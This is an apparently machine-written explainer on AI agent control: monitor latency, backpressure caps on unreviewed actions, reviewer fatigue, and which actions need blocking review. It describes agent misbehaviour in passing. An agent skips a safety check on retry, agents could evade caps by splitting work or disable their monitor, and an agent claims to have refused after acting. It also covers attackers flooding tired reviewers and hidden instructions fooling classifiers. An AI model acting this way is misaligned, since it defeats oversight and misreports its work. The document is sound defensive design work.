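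### Can an agent use an advisory's age?

The evidence on age comes from tool results, such as the answer to a database query. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a genuine result from the wrong file-sharing task. When the result's age was hidden, the model shared the wrong file in all ten runs. When a very old result came with its age and version numbers, the error rate fell to six in ten. Showing the same details on newer results had no effect. Age was only a clue, though, because a result from the wrong task is wrong however recent it is.

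Telling the agent plainly that the earlier authorisation was no longer in force worked better, reducing mistakes from ten in ten to two in ten. That drop is unlikely to be luck, although with so few runs a drop from ten to six could be.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 18 models with people's judgements about when an assistant should look something up again and when it could rely on an earlier answer. A share price, for example, may need a new check within minutes, unlike the radius of the Earth. Guessing would score 50%, and no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message.

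Timestamps made most of the models check more often, including when people thought a check was unnecessary. A general reminder that time had passed had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, and training on such cases greatly improved several small ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Until someone shows that agents respond correctly to advisories that arrive while they work, the runtime should interpret an advisory's age for them. "This approval has expired, so request a new one" is a safer message than a timestamp alone.

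### Should advice reach the agent or only its runtime?

Anthropic and Apollo Research differ mainly on whether to tell the agent about problems that a monitor finds after the action. Anthropic's auto mode sends its refusals and its warnings about sub-agents back to the agent, and also warns the agent when something it has read looks like an attempt to hijack it. Apollo's Watcher can refuse a call too, but its trailing review reports only to people.

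#### The case for telling the agent

An agent that knows why it cannot do something can look for another way, so a single false alarm in auto mode does little harm. *ToolSafe* (2026) similarly found on two benchmarks that feedback from a safety monitor reduced unsafe tool calls and helped the agent finish its legitimate work, while a system that ended the run when it detected an attack lowered the completion rate.

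Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain's approval tool in cases where a record changed after someone had approved an edit. In 20 runs with the four larger models, the agents reread the record after the edit was refused, then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

Agents do not always recover so well. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that guardrails on a coding agent produced 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, but in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work unfinished. A refusal should therefore specify what the agent may still do, as the release instructions did by naming staging.

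#### The case for keeping warnings away from it

A warning can make an agent fail at a task it was doing well. In one set-up tested in *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small model watched an agent and predicted whether it would fail its task. If failure seemed likely, the agent received a warning after its action had run. The predictions were accurate, yet success rates fell for all three agents on two benchmarks. One agent's success rate on a question-answering test dropped from 64% to about 36%. On a third benchmark, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, the warnings made little difference.

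Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent would fail without help, *r* the share of those failures that an intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot on the third benchmark, *p* was 89%, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, for a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. An agent with the same *r* and *d* that failed only 40% of its tasks would lose about 29 points. These warnings were about task failure, and a safety warning may be worth sending even if it causes some tasks to fail. But a vague message that something may be wrong has a downside even when it is right.

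An agent could also use a warning to get around the monitor. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Warning an agent about suspected deliberate misconduct would reveal what the monitor can detect. Agents that learn to obey warnings might also obey fake ones that an attacker plants in a web page.

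Apollo Research does not explain its choice in the Watcher manual's description of the two kinds of review, but timing may be part of the reason. By the time a scheduled Deep Review begins, the agent has usually stopped working and can't be notified.

#### The case for enforcing advice outside the agent

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with enforcement. In one set-up, an agent could ask a second model to predict an action's consequences and was free to ignore the answer. In the other, a gate used the prediction to allow the action or send it back for revision.

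On office-style digital tasks, optional advice changed the safety scores of four agents by between −3.4 and +2.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the gate raised all four by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Optional advice may have helped less partly because the agents asked for it in only 25% to 47% of runs. Runs with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as runs without predictions, and three of the four agents completed less of their work. On household tasks in a simulator, neither approach was consistently safer.

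A further test suggests that the gate could protect the system even when the agent got no useful advice from it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with irrelevant text for one agent, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but its task completion score fell by 10.5. Without useful explanations, the agent had more trouble finding an acceptable way to finish.

Enforcement has to happen where tools run. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in several popular agent frameworks, a rejection could arrive too late and cancelled work could keep running. Moving the check to the tool itself fixed every such failure in the tests.

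The runtime should therefore enforce every valid restriction, whether or not the agent knows about it. The agent should receive facts that affect its next step, such as a withdrawn approval or a wrong price, along with any permitted alternative. Suspicions about its conduct should go to the runtime and to a person. No study has compared this arrangement with alternatives, but it lets the agent benefit from notices without relying on it to obey them.

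### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured how agents respond to safety advisories of different, known ages. Santos-Grueiro varied whether a notice arrived, but not how old it was. Zhi et al. and Cheng et al. varied age or elapsed time, but they used tool results rather than notices about what the agent may or must not do.

Researchers could test how agents handle stale advisories by giving an agent the same approval based on evidence that is five seconds, five minutes or five hours old. At each age, the relevant fact should have changed in half the runs, so that the agent cannot succeed just by distrusting anything old. Some agents would see the age of the evidence and others would not. Researchers could then repeat the test with warnings, including old warnings that arrive after a newer approval.

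Researchers would also need to send the advisory to the agent alone, to the runtime alone and to both. For each combination, they should count harmful actions, unnecessary checks and unfinished tasks. If agents did no better when they could see the advisory's age, developers could leave the age out of the agent's context and have the runtime apply the expiry rule.

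## How can an agent be slowed to the pace of its monitor?

The runtime can count the actions that the monitor has not yet judged and pause the agent when the count reaches a cap. Engineers call this backpressure. It keeps the agent from working faster than verdicts arrive. Without a cap, a monitor that is even slightly slower than the agent falls further behind as the agent works.

### Why a busy monitor is a slow one

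Suppose a monitor can judge one action a second on average. Actions arrive at random moments, and some take longer to judge than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from an action's arrival to its verdict is

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the rate at which the monitor can judge actions and λ is the rate at which they arrive.

| Actions arriving per second | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a verdict |
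|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 seconds |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 seconds |
| 1.2 | 120% | No stable average; 12 minutes after an hour, and rising |

The delay rises steeply as load nears 100% because random arrivals come in clumps. A monitor at half load has plenty of idle time to clear a clump, but one at 99% has almost none. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing. If a monitor that checks one action a second receives 1.2, the backlog grows by one action every five seconds and reaches 720 after an hour, so a new action waits 12 minutes.

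The agent in the opening example acts every two seconds and would use half of this monitor's capacity. A second agent like it would bring the monitor to 100% of capacity, where the average wait in this model grows without limit. Agents that act at regular intervals would wait less than the formula predicts, and agents that issue bursts of quick commands would wait longer.

A monitor can have a long delay and still keep up with an agent. If it takes 30 seconds to review each action but reviews 15 at once, it finishes one every two seconds on average, as fast as the agent in the opening example acts. If it reviewed one at a time, it would be 1,680 actions behind after an hour and would need 14 hours to clear that backlog. An operator therefore has to measure both how long each verdict takes and how many the monitor completes per minute.

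*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) presents an untested engineering model that applies the same accounting to an organisation that reviews its agents. The backlog at the next step is the current backlog plus new items, minus the items that reviewers can handle, and it never falls below zero. The paper's condition for keeping up is that average arrivals do not exceed review capacity, but a queue that varies randomly also needs some spare capacity. The model counts new powers as review work too. An agent that connects itself to a payment system needs a review before it makes any payments, so the load can grow even if the agent acts no faster.

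Refusals add work too, because the agent usually tries again. If 0.9 new actions arrive each second and one verdict in ten leads to another attempt, the monitor receives 0.9 / (1 − 0.1) = 1 action a second, the most it can handle. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this retry loop in a model of people who check AI-written work. In the model, AI can reduce the average time that people spend on each task and still make tasks wait longer.

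### When more updates make the news older

A monitor often needs to know the current state of a system as well as what the agent did. It might receive regular readings of the free disk space, for example. Engineers measure how current such knowledge is by its age of information, which *The Age of Information* (2016) defines as the time since the newest update received was created:

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*)

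Here *t* is the present and *u*(*t*) is the timestamp on that update. The age rises by one second every second and drops when a newer update arrives. If readings leave every 10 seconds and take 3 seconds to arrive, the age climbs from 3 seconds to 13, then drops back to 3.

Sending readings more often seems a sure way to keep the age low. But *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) explains that if a source sends updates as fast as it can, they pile up on the way and are old when they arrive. Sending too few also leaves the receiver with old news. For the simple queue above, with updates handled in order of arrival, the average age is

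(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ² / (1 − ρ))

where ρ = λ/μ is the share of capacity in use. With a capacity of one update a second, the results are:

| Updates sent per second | Average age of the newest update received |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.9 | 10.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 seconds |

The best rate is about 0.53 updates a second. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the number of updates but makes the latest information almost three times as old.

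Another remedy is to handle the newest update first. *The Age of Information* points out that if each update describes the complete current state, the receiver no longer needs the older ones in the queue.

The runtime should drop outdated readings but keep every action in the monitor's queue. A new reading of the disk space replaces the previous one, but an agent's latest edit does not replace the email it sent a minute earlier. If the monitor discarded the older record, nobody would check the email.

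### A cap on unreviewed actions

Little's law, a general result about queues, shows what a cap does to an agent's speed. Over a long period,

average number in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

The opening agent takes 0.5 actions a second and gets each advisory after 30 seconds, so it has 0.5 × 30 = 15 unreviewed actions at any moment. If the runtime fixes the largest number allowed, the law gives the agent's highest average speed:

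| Cap on unreviewed actions | Delay of each advisory | Highest average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 seconds | 0.67 actions a second |
| 20 | 60 seconds | One action every 3 seconds |
| 5 | 30 seconds | One action every 6 seconds |

A cap of 20 would not affect the agent in the opening example until the delay passed 40 seconds. A cap of five would stretch an hour's work to three hours, still far less time than the work would take if every action waited for its advisory.

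The cap also limits how far a mistake can spread. In the online shop described earlier, the agent set a wrong price at action 12 and the warning arrived after action 27. With a cap of five and a monitor that judges actions in order, the agent would have stopped after action 16. It would have saved the wrong bundle price but not published the price list, emailed the 40 customers or booked the advertisement.

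The cap keeps an overloaded monitor's queue short. When agents that could take 1.2 actions a second share a monitor that handles one a second, a cap of 20 slows them to one action a second, and each verdict takes about 20 seconds. The agents lose a sixth of their speed, but the delay no longer climbs past 12 minutes.

The cap needs only a few lines of logic:

```
before each action:
    while unreviewed >= 20:
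        wait for a verdict, or until the pause reaches 5 minutes
        if the pause has reached 5 minutes:
            alert the operator and switch to the fallback
    unreviewed = unreviewed + 1
    run the action and send its record to the monitor

when a verdict arrives:
    if it is the first verdict on that action:
        unreviewed = unreviewed - 1
    if it is a warning:
        pause all work that depends on the action
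```

For the cap to work, the runtime must check the count and add to it in one indivisible step, or two agents could both take the last place. Sub-agents must share the cap of the agent that launched them, or an agent could escape it by splitting up its work. Only a real verdict should free a place. If a failed review also freed one, the cap would stop limiting calls during an outage, which is also when Watcher's "allow" setting lets ungraded calls run.

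Even with a cap of one, the action runs before the monitor judges it, so the cap does not amount to blocking review. Although the arithmetic is well established, nobody seems to have published a test of such a cap on an agent's safety monitor. The closest tests concern the limits that AI companies place on how many requests a customer may send to their models.

### Rate limits, priorities and risk classes

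*HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and their model provider. It counts the requests sent in the past minute, and when the count reaches a limit, it holds the next request until the oldest one is more than a minute old. It also pauses agents when the provider reports that little capacity remains.

A fixed rate limit suits a monitor whose speed hardly varies. Suppose the operator allows 0.9 actions a second because the monitor can judge one a second. If the monitor slows to 0.8, the backlog grows by 360 actions an hour even though every agent obeys the limit. A cap on the number of actions awaiting a verdict adjusts automatically, because slower verdicts make room for new actions more slowly, but it lets an agent act in a rapid burst until it reaches the cap. A runtime could use the rate limit to smooth out bursts and the cap to limit the backlog.

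HiveMind can also adjust its limit on simultaneous requests, using a method borrowed from internet congestion control. It raises the limit in small steps while responses are quick and halves it when they slow down. For a monitor with a target delay of 30 seconds, the runtime might cut eight active agents to four as soon as the delay passed the target, so that the backlog could clear, then bring the others back one at a time to avoid causing another.

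When several agents share a monitor, the runtime can pause the least important ones first. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) tested a gate that holds back work when a supplier's limit is the bottleneck. With a mix of priorities, the gate raised a fairness score from 0.60 to 0.89 (1 is perfectly fair) and cut the longest waits for high-priority work about eightfold. A similar gate might let a security fix reach the monitor before a routine cleanup, but the test measured speed and fairness, not safety. Urgent work can also be the most dangerous, so the monitor should still review every action, with priority setting only the order.

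Limits help only if they apply to the resource that is scarce. Jarmak replayed 11 weeks of agents' work under different scheduling rules, and the rules made a difference only in the pool where demand regularly exceeded capacity. Limiting the number of agents does little good if the scarce resource is a reviewer's attention and one agent produces most of the requests.

The runtime can set separate caps for different levels of risk. It might allow 20 unreviewed edits to files under version control but only two unreviewed changes to shared settings. If the monitor's reviews arrive 30 seconds late, the agent could change a shared setting every 15 seconds on average, while its ordinary edits continued at nearly full speed. The cap is zero for actions that must always wait for review.

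Counting actions can understate the work, because a script with ten commands takes longer to review than a single command. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, discusses this problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. One patent application may have three claims and ten pages, and another may have 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. Naito therefore multiplies the number of items, *V*, by the time each needs, *L*, and requires that the result stay within the reviewers' capacity, *C*:

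*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

An office cannot read every application in advance to estimate how long its review will take, so Naito proposes a score based on features that a computer can count. For an agent, these might include the number of files changed, lines altered and commands in a script. If the cap limited the total score instead of the number of actions, the agent could not get round it by packing ten commands into one file. Naito has not tested whether such a score predicts the time reviewers need.

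### Easing the load on the monitor

Slowing an agent costs working time, so an operator may prefer to give the monitor less to do or make it faster.

**Sampling** does not slow the agent. At 1.2 actions a second, reviewing a random three-quarters of the actions reduces the monitor's load to 0.9 a second, and the average time to a verdict falls to ten seconds. But a harmful action then has a one-in-four chance of never being reviewed, and any cap on unreviewed actions has to exclude those left out of the sample.

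**A faster first stage**, like the one in auto mode, sends only doubtful actions to a slower model. If the quick check takes 0.1 seconds and forwards one action in ten, and the slower model takes a second, the average time per action is 0.1 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.2 seconds. The monitor can then handle five actions a second instead of one. But the slower model never reviews harmful actions that the quick check approves.

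**A monitor that reasons while logs arrive** does not have to stop reading in order to think. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, built one in which a quick check flags important parts of a log and a background process reasons about them as more entries come in. They tested it on 34 tasks in which a running program might have a fault such as a memory leak. One of their two models gave these results:

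| How the monitor works | Correct answers | Computing steps | Share of events seen before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 61.8% | 8,452 | 100% |
| May answer early | 47.1% | 6,641 | 59% |
| Skips parts that look unimportant | 26.5% | 3,686 | 66% |
| Reasons while the log arrives | 55.9% | 3,837 | 55% |

The new design used less than half the computing steps of the slowest monitor and answered after about half the events. It got two fewer tasks right, a difference too small to show that it is less accurate. Skipping parts of the log saved about as much computing but reduced accuracy far more, which suggests that it is risky to let a monitor that is short of time choose what to ignore.

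The researchers also found that a monitor can fall behind by reasoning for too long. Their monitor spent so long on unrelated issues that its accuracy was below 10% until they told it to focus on resource problems and keep its reasoning short. A cap would have paused the agent while the monitor worked through those unrelated issues. The tests did not involve harmful actions by agents, and the design needs direct control of the model's internal memory, which customers of a commercial AI service usually do not have.

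**More reviewers** keep full coverage, at the cost of their wages. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, gives the standard formula for a team of *c* people who share one queue. The average wait before someone starts on a request is

*P* / (*c*μ − λ)

where *P* is the chance that everyone is busy when the request arrives. The table applies the formula to reviewers who can each handle ten requests an hour.

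| Change | One reviewer, 9.5 requests an hour | Ten reviewers, 95 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Add one reviewer | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Halve the number of requests | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |

*SARC* argues that an overloaded team gains more from halving the requests than from hiring more reviewers. The table supports this for a team of ten reviewers but not for a single reviewer, where hiring a second doubles the capacity. The paper suggests halving the requests by telling the agent which actions will need approval, so that it plans around them. This slows planning, and the runtime still has to enforce the rules because the agent may misjudge them.

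Hiring more reviewers also delays overload only briefly if the load keeps growing. Naito considers a load that grows by 30% a year while the number of reviewers stays the same. Doubling that number once postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years, because the smaller load keeps growing at the same rate. Slowing the growth works better, and halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

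Naito simulated a cap on the load admitted to review and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. Naito assumed the ranges for growth and capacity, and the advantage usually disappeared if the cap's effect wore off within about six years. The institutions in the analysis cannot control how many people apply to them, but a company that runs its own agents has an easier problem because it can start fewer. It can also copy an AI monitor as quickly as it copies agents if it pays for the computing, so the argument for a cap applies mainly to human review.

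### Human reviewers get tired

The queue formulas don't account for verdicts getting worse over the course of a day. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Time pressure has a similar effect on professionals. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

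If people miss more as they tire, asking them to review more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) explored this in a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that reached a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

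The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews. Each further review reduces its reliability by two percentage points, until it catches only 20% of dangerous actions. Turan tried many thresholds to find the safest share of actions to send for review.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
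|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions was safer than reviewing all of them. Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. No human reviewers took part. The miss rates depend on a weak scoring model and a difficult set of actions, and they may be too low because real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

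In the simulation, the operator can only run each action without review or add it to one reviewer's load. Backpressure adds a third option, holding the action until the reviewer has rested or a colleague has time. Under the simulation's assumptions, three people who could each do 50 reviews before tiring could divide the 125 actions between them and miss nothing. The agent would have to wait for them, but the operator would not have to choose between unreviewed actions and careless reviews.

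An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. When it sent 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions before it began to work. With 250, both settings failed equally badly. A cap on the number of requests from any one agent or user would make it harder to flood the reviewer.

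Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk and period of time. To see whether reviewers are near their limit, they suggest tracking how long requests have waited and each reviewer's approvals per hour, time spent per request and rate of disagreement with the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

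Reid and colleagues describe a way to find the maximum request rate, but they do not propose a figure. The operator secretly inserts known mistakes among the requests and measures how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 at ten requests an hour but only 11 of 20 at 30 an hour. The right limit is then well below 30, even if the reviewer can clear the queue at that speed. Tests like this would also supply the real fatigue curve that Turan's simulation lacks. Reid and colleagues recommend the whole scheme but report no trial of it.

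*SARC* adds a limit on how long an action may wait for a person. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes, and the system refuses it if nobody has answered. Refusal is a safe default for a purchase, but it makes the agent's performance depend on staffing. If the ten reviewers in the earlier table received 95 such orders an hour, up to 36% would time out before anyone looked at them. An eleventh reviewer would cut that to about 5%. Both figures are upper estimates, because refused orders leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest.

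### When slowing the agent causes trouble

A pause can last forever if the agent and its monitor are waiting for each other. If the cap is five and the monitor reviews actions in batches of ten, the agent stops after five actions, the batch never fills, and so the monitor never starts. A monitor can also get stuck if it needs a test result that only the paused agent can produce. The monitor should therefore start on a partial batch after a short wait, and the runtime should reserve a few slots for actions that gather evidence without changing anything. The time limit in the algorithm above catches any deadlock that the designers did not foresee.

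Urgent work can get stuck behind routine work. If the agent in the online shop has used all 20 places to resize photographs, it cannot correct the price of the coffee machine until the monitor has reviewed some of that work. The runtime could reserve four places for repairs, and an order to stop the agent should never wait in the same queue. If urgent work always went first, a steady supply of it would leave the photographs waiting indefinitely. Raising an item's priority as it ages would prevent that. Jarmak recommends showing whoever submitted the work its place in the queue and how long it has been there. When the queue is full, the system should openly reject the least important work instead of accepting it and never running it.

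Retries can make a slow monitor fail. If the runtime resends every request that has waited 30 seconds, a monitor that takes 40 seconds receives each request twice and slows down further. Drawing on experience with large web services, Jarmak recommends capping retries at a set share of total traffic and varying the delay before each one so that retries do not all arrive together. The backlog after an outage also competes with new work, so the operator should release it gradually. Jarmak proposes an experiment to find the right pace for a group of agents but does not report running it.

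People will also want to raise the cap. If the monitor's delay grows from 30 to 60 seconds, a cap of 20 unreviewed actions slows the agent to one action every three seconds. Raising the cap to 40 restores the old speed, but a warning may then arrive after twice as many actions. People waiting for the agent notice the extra speed immediately but don't see the added risk until something goes wrong. *Queue & AI* identifies a similar temptation in human review, where lighter checking can be rational when reviewers' attention is scarce. An organisation could treat a change to the cap like any other change to a safety control, by recording the reason and requiring approval from someone who does not depend on the agent's output. If the agent reaches the cap every day, that is a sign that the monitor needs more capacity.

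Finally, a cap can stop an agent halfway through a task, just as an expired approval could leave a shop's website offline in the middle of a move. To avoid this, the runtime can group steps that belong together and let the agent start a group only when the cap has room for all its steps. If a group is too large for the cap, the monitor should review the whole plan before the agent starts.

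## Which actions must wait for a fresh verdict?

An action should wait for a fresh verdict if a late one would come after serious, irreparable harm, and if preventing that harm is worth the delay. For a coding agent, this usually means deleting backups, publishing software or changing the monitor's own settings. Editing a file under version control doesn't need to wait.

### What waiting saves

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *H* the full harm if nobody catches it. Blocking review catches a harmful action with probability *d_b* and prevents all the harm. Asynchronous review catches it with probability *d_a*, but part of the harm, *U*, can no longer be repaired when the verdict arrives. *U* should include the cost of the repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, likewise treats an action as irreversible if compensating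 for it would cost too much.

Under blocking review, harm occurs only when the monitor misses the action, so the expected harm is

*p* × (1 − *d_b*) × *H*

Under asynchronous review, a caught action still costs *U* and a missed one costs *H*, which gives

*p* × [*H* − *d_a* × (*H* − *U*)]

Waiting saves the difference:

*p* × [*d_b* × *H* − *d_a* × (*H* − *U*)]

This example assumes a one in 10,000 chance of $50,000 of harm. It uses 0.83 for *d_b* because auto mode's monitor missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. It uses 0.90 for *d_a*, on the assumption that a slower reviewer who sees more of the session catches more. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have published both rates for the same set of actions.

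Waiting saves $4.15 if the action is irreversible (*U* = *H*). It costs $0.35 if the action is fully reversible (*U* = 0), because the late reviewer catches more and can undo everything it catches.

The 35-cent loss depends entirely on the guess that late review is more accurate. The $4.15 saving is more robust. The estimate of *d_b* comes from only 52 cases, so the true value could be as low as 0.70, but waiting would still save $3.50. An operator can also run both kinds of review on the same action. If their misses are independent, adding blocking review to asynchronous review saves $4.15 on the irreversible action and about 42 cents on the reversible one.

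The operator has to weigh this against the cost of delay and false alarms. If an hour of the agent's time is worth $60, a 30-second wait costs 50 cents. Auto mode's false-alarm rate is 0.4%, so if each false alarm costs $2, false alarms add less than a cent. The total is about 51 cents, so the irreversible action should wait and the reversible one should not, even if both reviews are available.

The next table gives the net gain from holding the irreversible action, after those costs:

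| Chance of harm | One-second wait | 30-second wait | Ten-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.39 | −$0.09 | −$9.59 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.13 | $3.64 | −$5.86 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $41.48 | $40.99 | $31.49 |

An operator will rarely know *p* to within a factor of ten, but often doesn't need to. With a 30-second wait, holding this action is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 82,000. With a ten-minute wait, the threshold is about 1 in 4,100. If the agent can do other work while it waits, the delay loses less work, so more actions should wait.

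The delay before the asynchronous verdict also matters, because *U* grows with time. With the inputs above and a 30-second blocking review, waiting is worthwhile if at least about 19% of the harm would be beyond repair by the time the asynchronous verdict arrived. If a wrong setting does permanent damage at a steady rate for an hour, the damage reaches that level after about 11 minutes. An operator can therefore let the agent change the setting at once if the asynchronous monitor answers in 30 seconds, but should hold the change if the review starts only after an hour of inactivity.

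### Ten actions of a coding agent

The table below applies the formula to ten actions, with the same detection rates. The chances, amounts and shares are invented, and an operator would replace them with local estimates. Waiting for a new verdict pays if it saves more than the 51 cents it costs.

| Action | Chance of harm | Full harm | Share beyond repair | Saved by waiting | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
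| Read a project file | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 0% | About $0 | Nothing before it runs |
| Edit a file under version control | 1 in 100 | $20 | 5% | About $0 | Review afterwards |
| Run tests in a disposable environment | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | 5% | About $0 | Review afterwards |
| Save work to the agent's own branch | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | 10% | About $0 | Review afterwards |
| Install a package on the project's list | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 90% | $0.37 | A standing approval for that version |
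| Change a shared settings file | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | 30% | $1.00 | An approval for this change to this version |
| Email a customer | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | 90% | $1.48 | A verdict on the exact text and recipient |
| Publish a package | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | 80% | $13.00 | A fresh verdict |
| Change the monitor's settings | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | 100% | $41.50 | A fresh verdict from someone independent of the agent |
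| Delete backups | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | 100% | $83.00 | A fresh verdict |

If the agent turns the monitor off, the late verdict may never come. In the formula, *d_a* then falls to zero, and the action becomes as urgent to check as an irreversible one, even though anyone with access can switch the setting back. Auto mode blocks changes to the monitor's settings by default. Both it and Apollo Research's Watcher reserve blocking review mainly for actions that could do lasting damage.

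Few of an agent's actions fall in the bottom rows. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those calls waited 30 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds would average 2.24 seconds per action, and an hour's work would take 67 minutes. But the agent would still send about 14 requests an hour, too many for a person who can handle ten. The 0.8% is also rough, because some of the calls may have been simulations and because Claude judged each call alone, which leaves out calls that look harmless but do damage together.

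Waghmare and Sufi propose a simpler rule that needs no estimate of *p* or *H*. They sort tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. If a tool has no effect, the agent uses it freely. If the agent can restore the earlier state, it acts and then notifies someone. If someone can compensate for the effect at a known, limited cost, the agent asks first or stays within an approved budget. If recovery would be hard, it asks every time. If the effect is irreversible, it never acts without explicit authorisation.

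The two rules give different answers for a routine email. If the worst outcome is $50 of confusion and the chance is one in 1,000, waiting saves four cents on average, so one rule has the agent send it. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would hold it because nobody can recall an email. Their policy is the better starting point for an operator with no record of what goes wrong, because it avoids guessing. Once the operator has records of thousands of such emails causing no trouble, holding them becomes hard to justify.

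Refusing irreversible actions, rather than making them wait for a verdict, can lower task performance. *POLAR* tested a gate that refused any change that could not be reversed well enough. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service work, average task reward rose in eight of 18 combinations. Weaker models gained on airline bookings, but the reward for one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Unlike a monitor that judges the request, the gate could not approve a change that was irreversible but correct, such as a cancellation the customer had clearly requested.

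The runtime should decide which actions wait, because agents often recognise a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found cases where an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cancelled one record when another also matched the request. In one part of the test, the model's final message mentioned the other match in 63% of these runs, after the cancellation had gone through.

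A second AI model shouldn't classify actions on its own either. AWS points out that if the classifier reads the same web page or email as the agent, hidden instructions there could cause it to label a dangerous request as low risk. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the kind of action and its target, along with signals such as unusual timing or frequency. A model's assessment can be considered, but the fixed rules determine the final classification.

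### When an old verdict is good enough

Some actions can rely on an earlier verdict. An approval to install version 2.4.1 of a package stays useful for weeks if the runtime checks that the package's hash still matches. An approval to delete a backup goes stale much sooner, because the deletion is safe only while another working copy exists, and that copy can disappear overnight.

A fresh verdict rests on evidence gathered for this action after the agent's earlier steps have taken effect, and it still holds at the commit point. Waiting for one is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the wait costs. If something invalidates an approval once every 30 days on average, an approval based on ten-minute-old evidence has about a 0.023% chance of having expired. If acting on an expired approval would cause $50,000 of permanent harm, the expected loss is $11.57. A new verdict based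 on 30-second-old evidence reduces that to 58 cents, provided the monitor notices the change, so it justifies a wait that costs 50 cents. For an action that could do only $50 of harm, the expected loss from using the old approval is about a cent, so the same wait isn't justified.

Even a high-stakes action needs the full wait for a fresh verdict only when it depends on facts that the runtime can't check itself, such as whether the user still wants the data.

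### Small steps that add up

Judging actions one at a time fails when many small actions share one mistake. Suppose an agent issues $40 refunds, each with a one in 100 chance of being wrong. Waiting for a verdict would save 33 cents per refund on average but cost 51 cents, so the agent goes ahead. But if it has misread the refund policy, all its refunds are wrong, and it could pay out $72,000 in an hour at one refund every two seconds.

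The runtime can prevent this with a budget for permanent harm. Before each action, it adds up *U* for all the actions the monitor has not yet judged and holds the next one if the total would pass a limit *B*:

(sum of *U* for unreviewed actions) + *U* of the next action ≤ *B*

With a limit of $500, the agent could issue 12 refunds, and the thirteenth would wait for a fresh verdict. The limit works like the cap on unreviewed actions in the previous section, but it counts money instead of actions, so 100 harmless edits wouldn't use it up.

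A verdict on each refund frees its share of the budget, so if every refund looks reasonable alone, the monitor approves them all and the agent never reaches the limit. The runtime therefore also needs a daily limit on total refunds, and individual approvals should not reset that total. When the agent reaches the daily limit, a reviewer should look at the refunds together.

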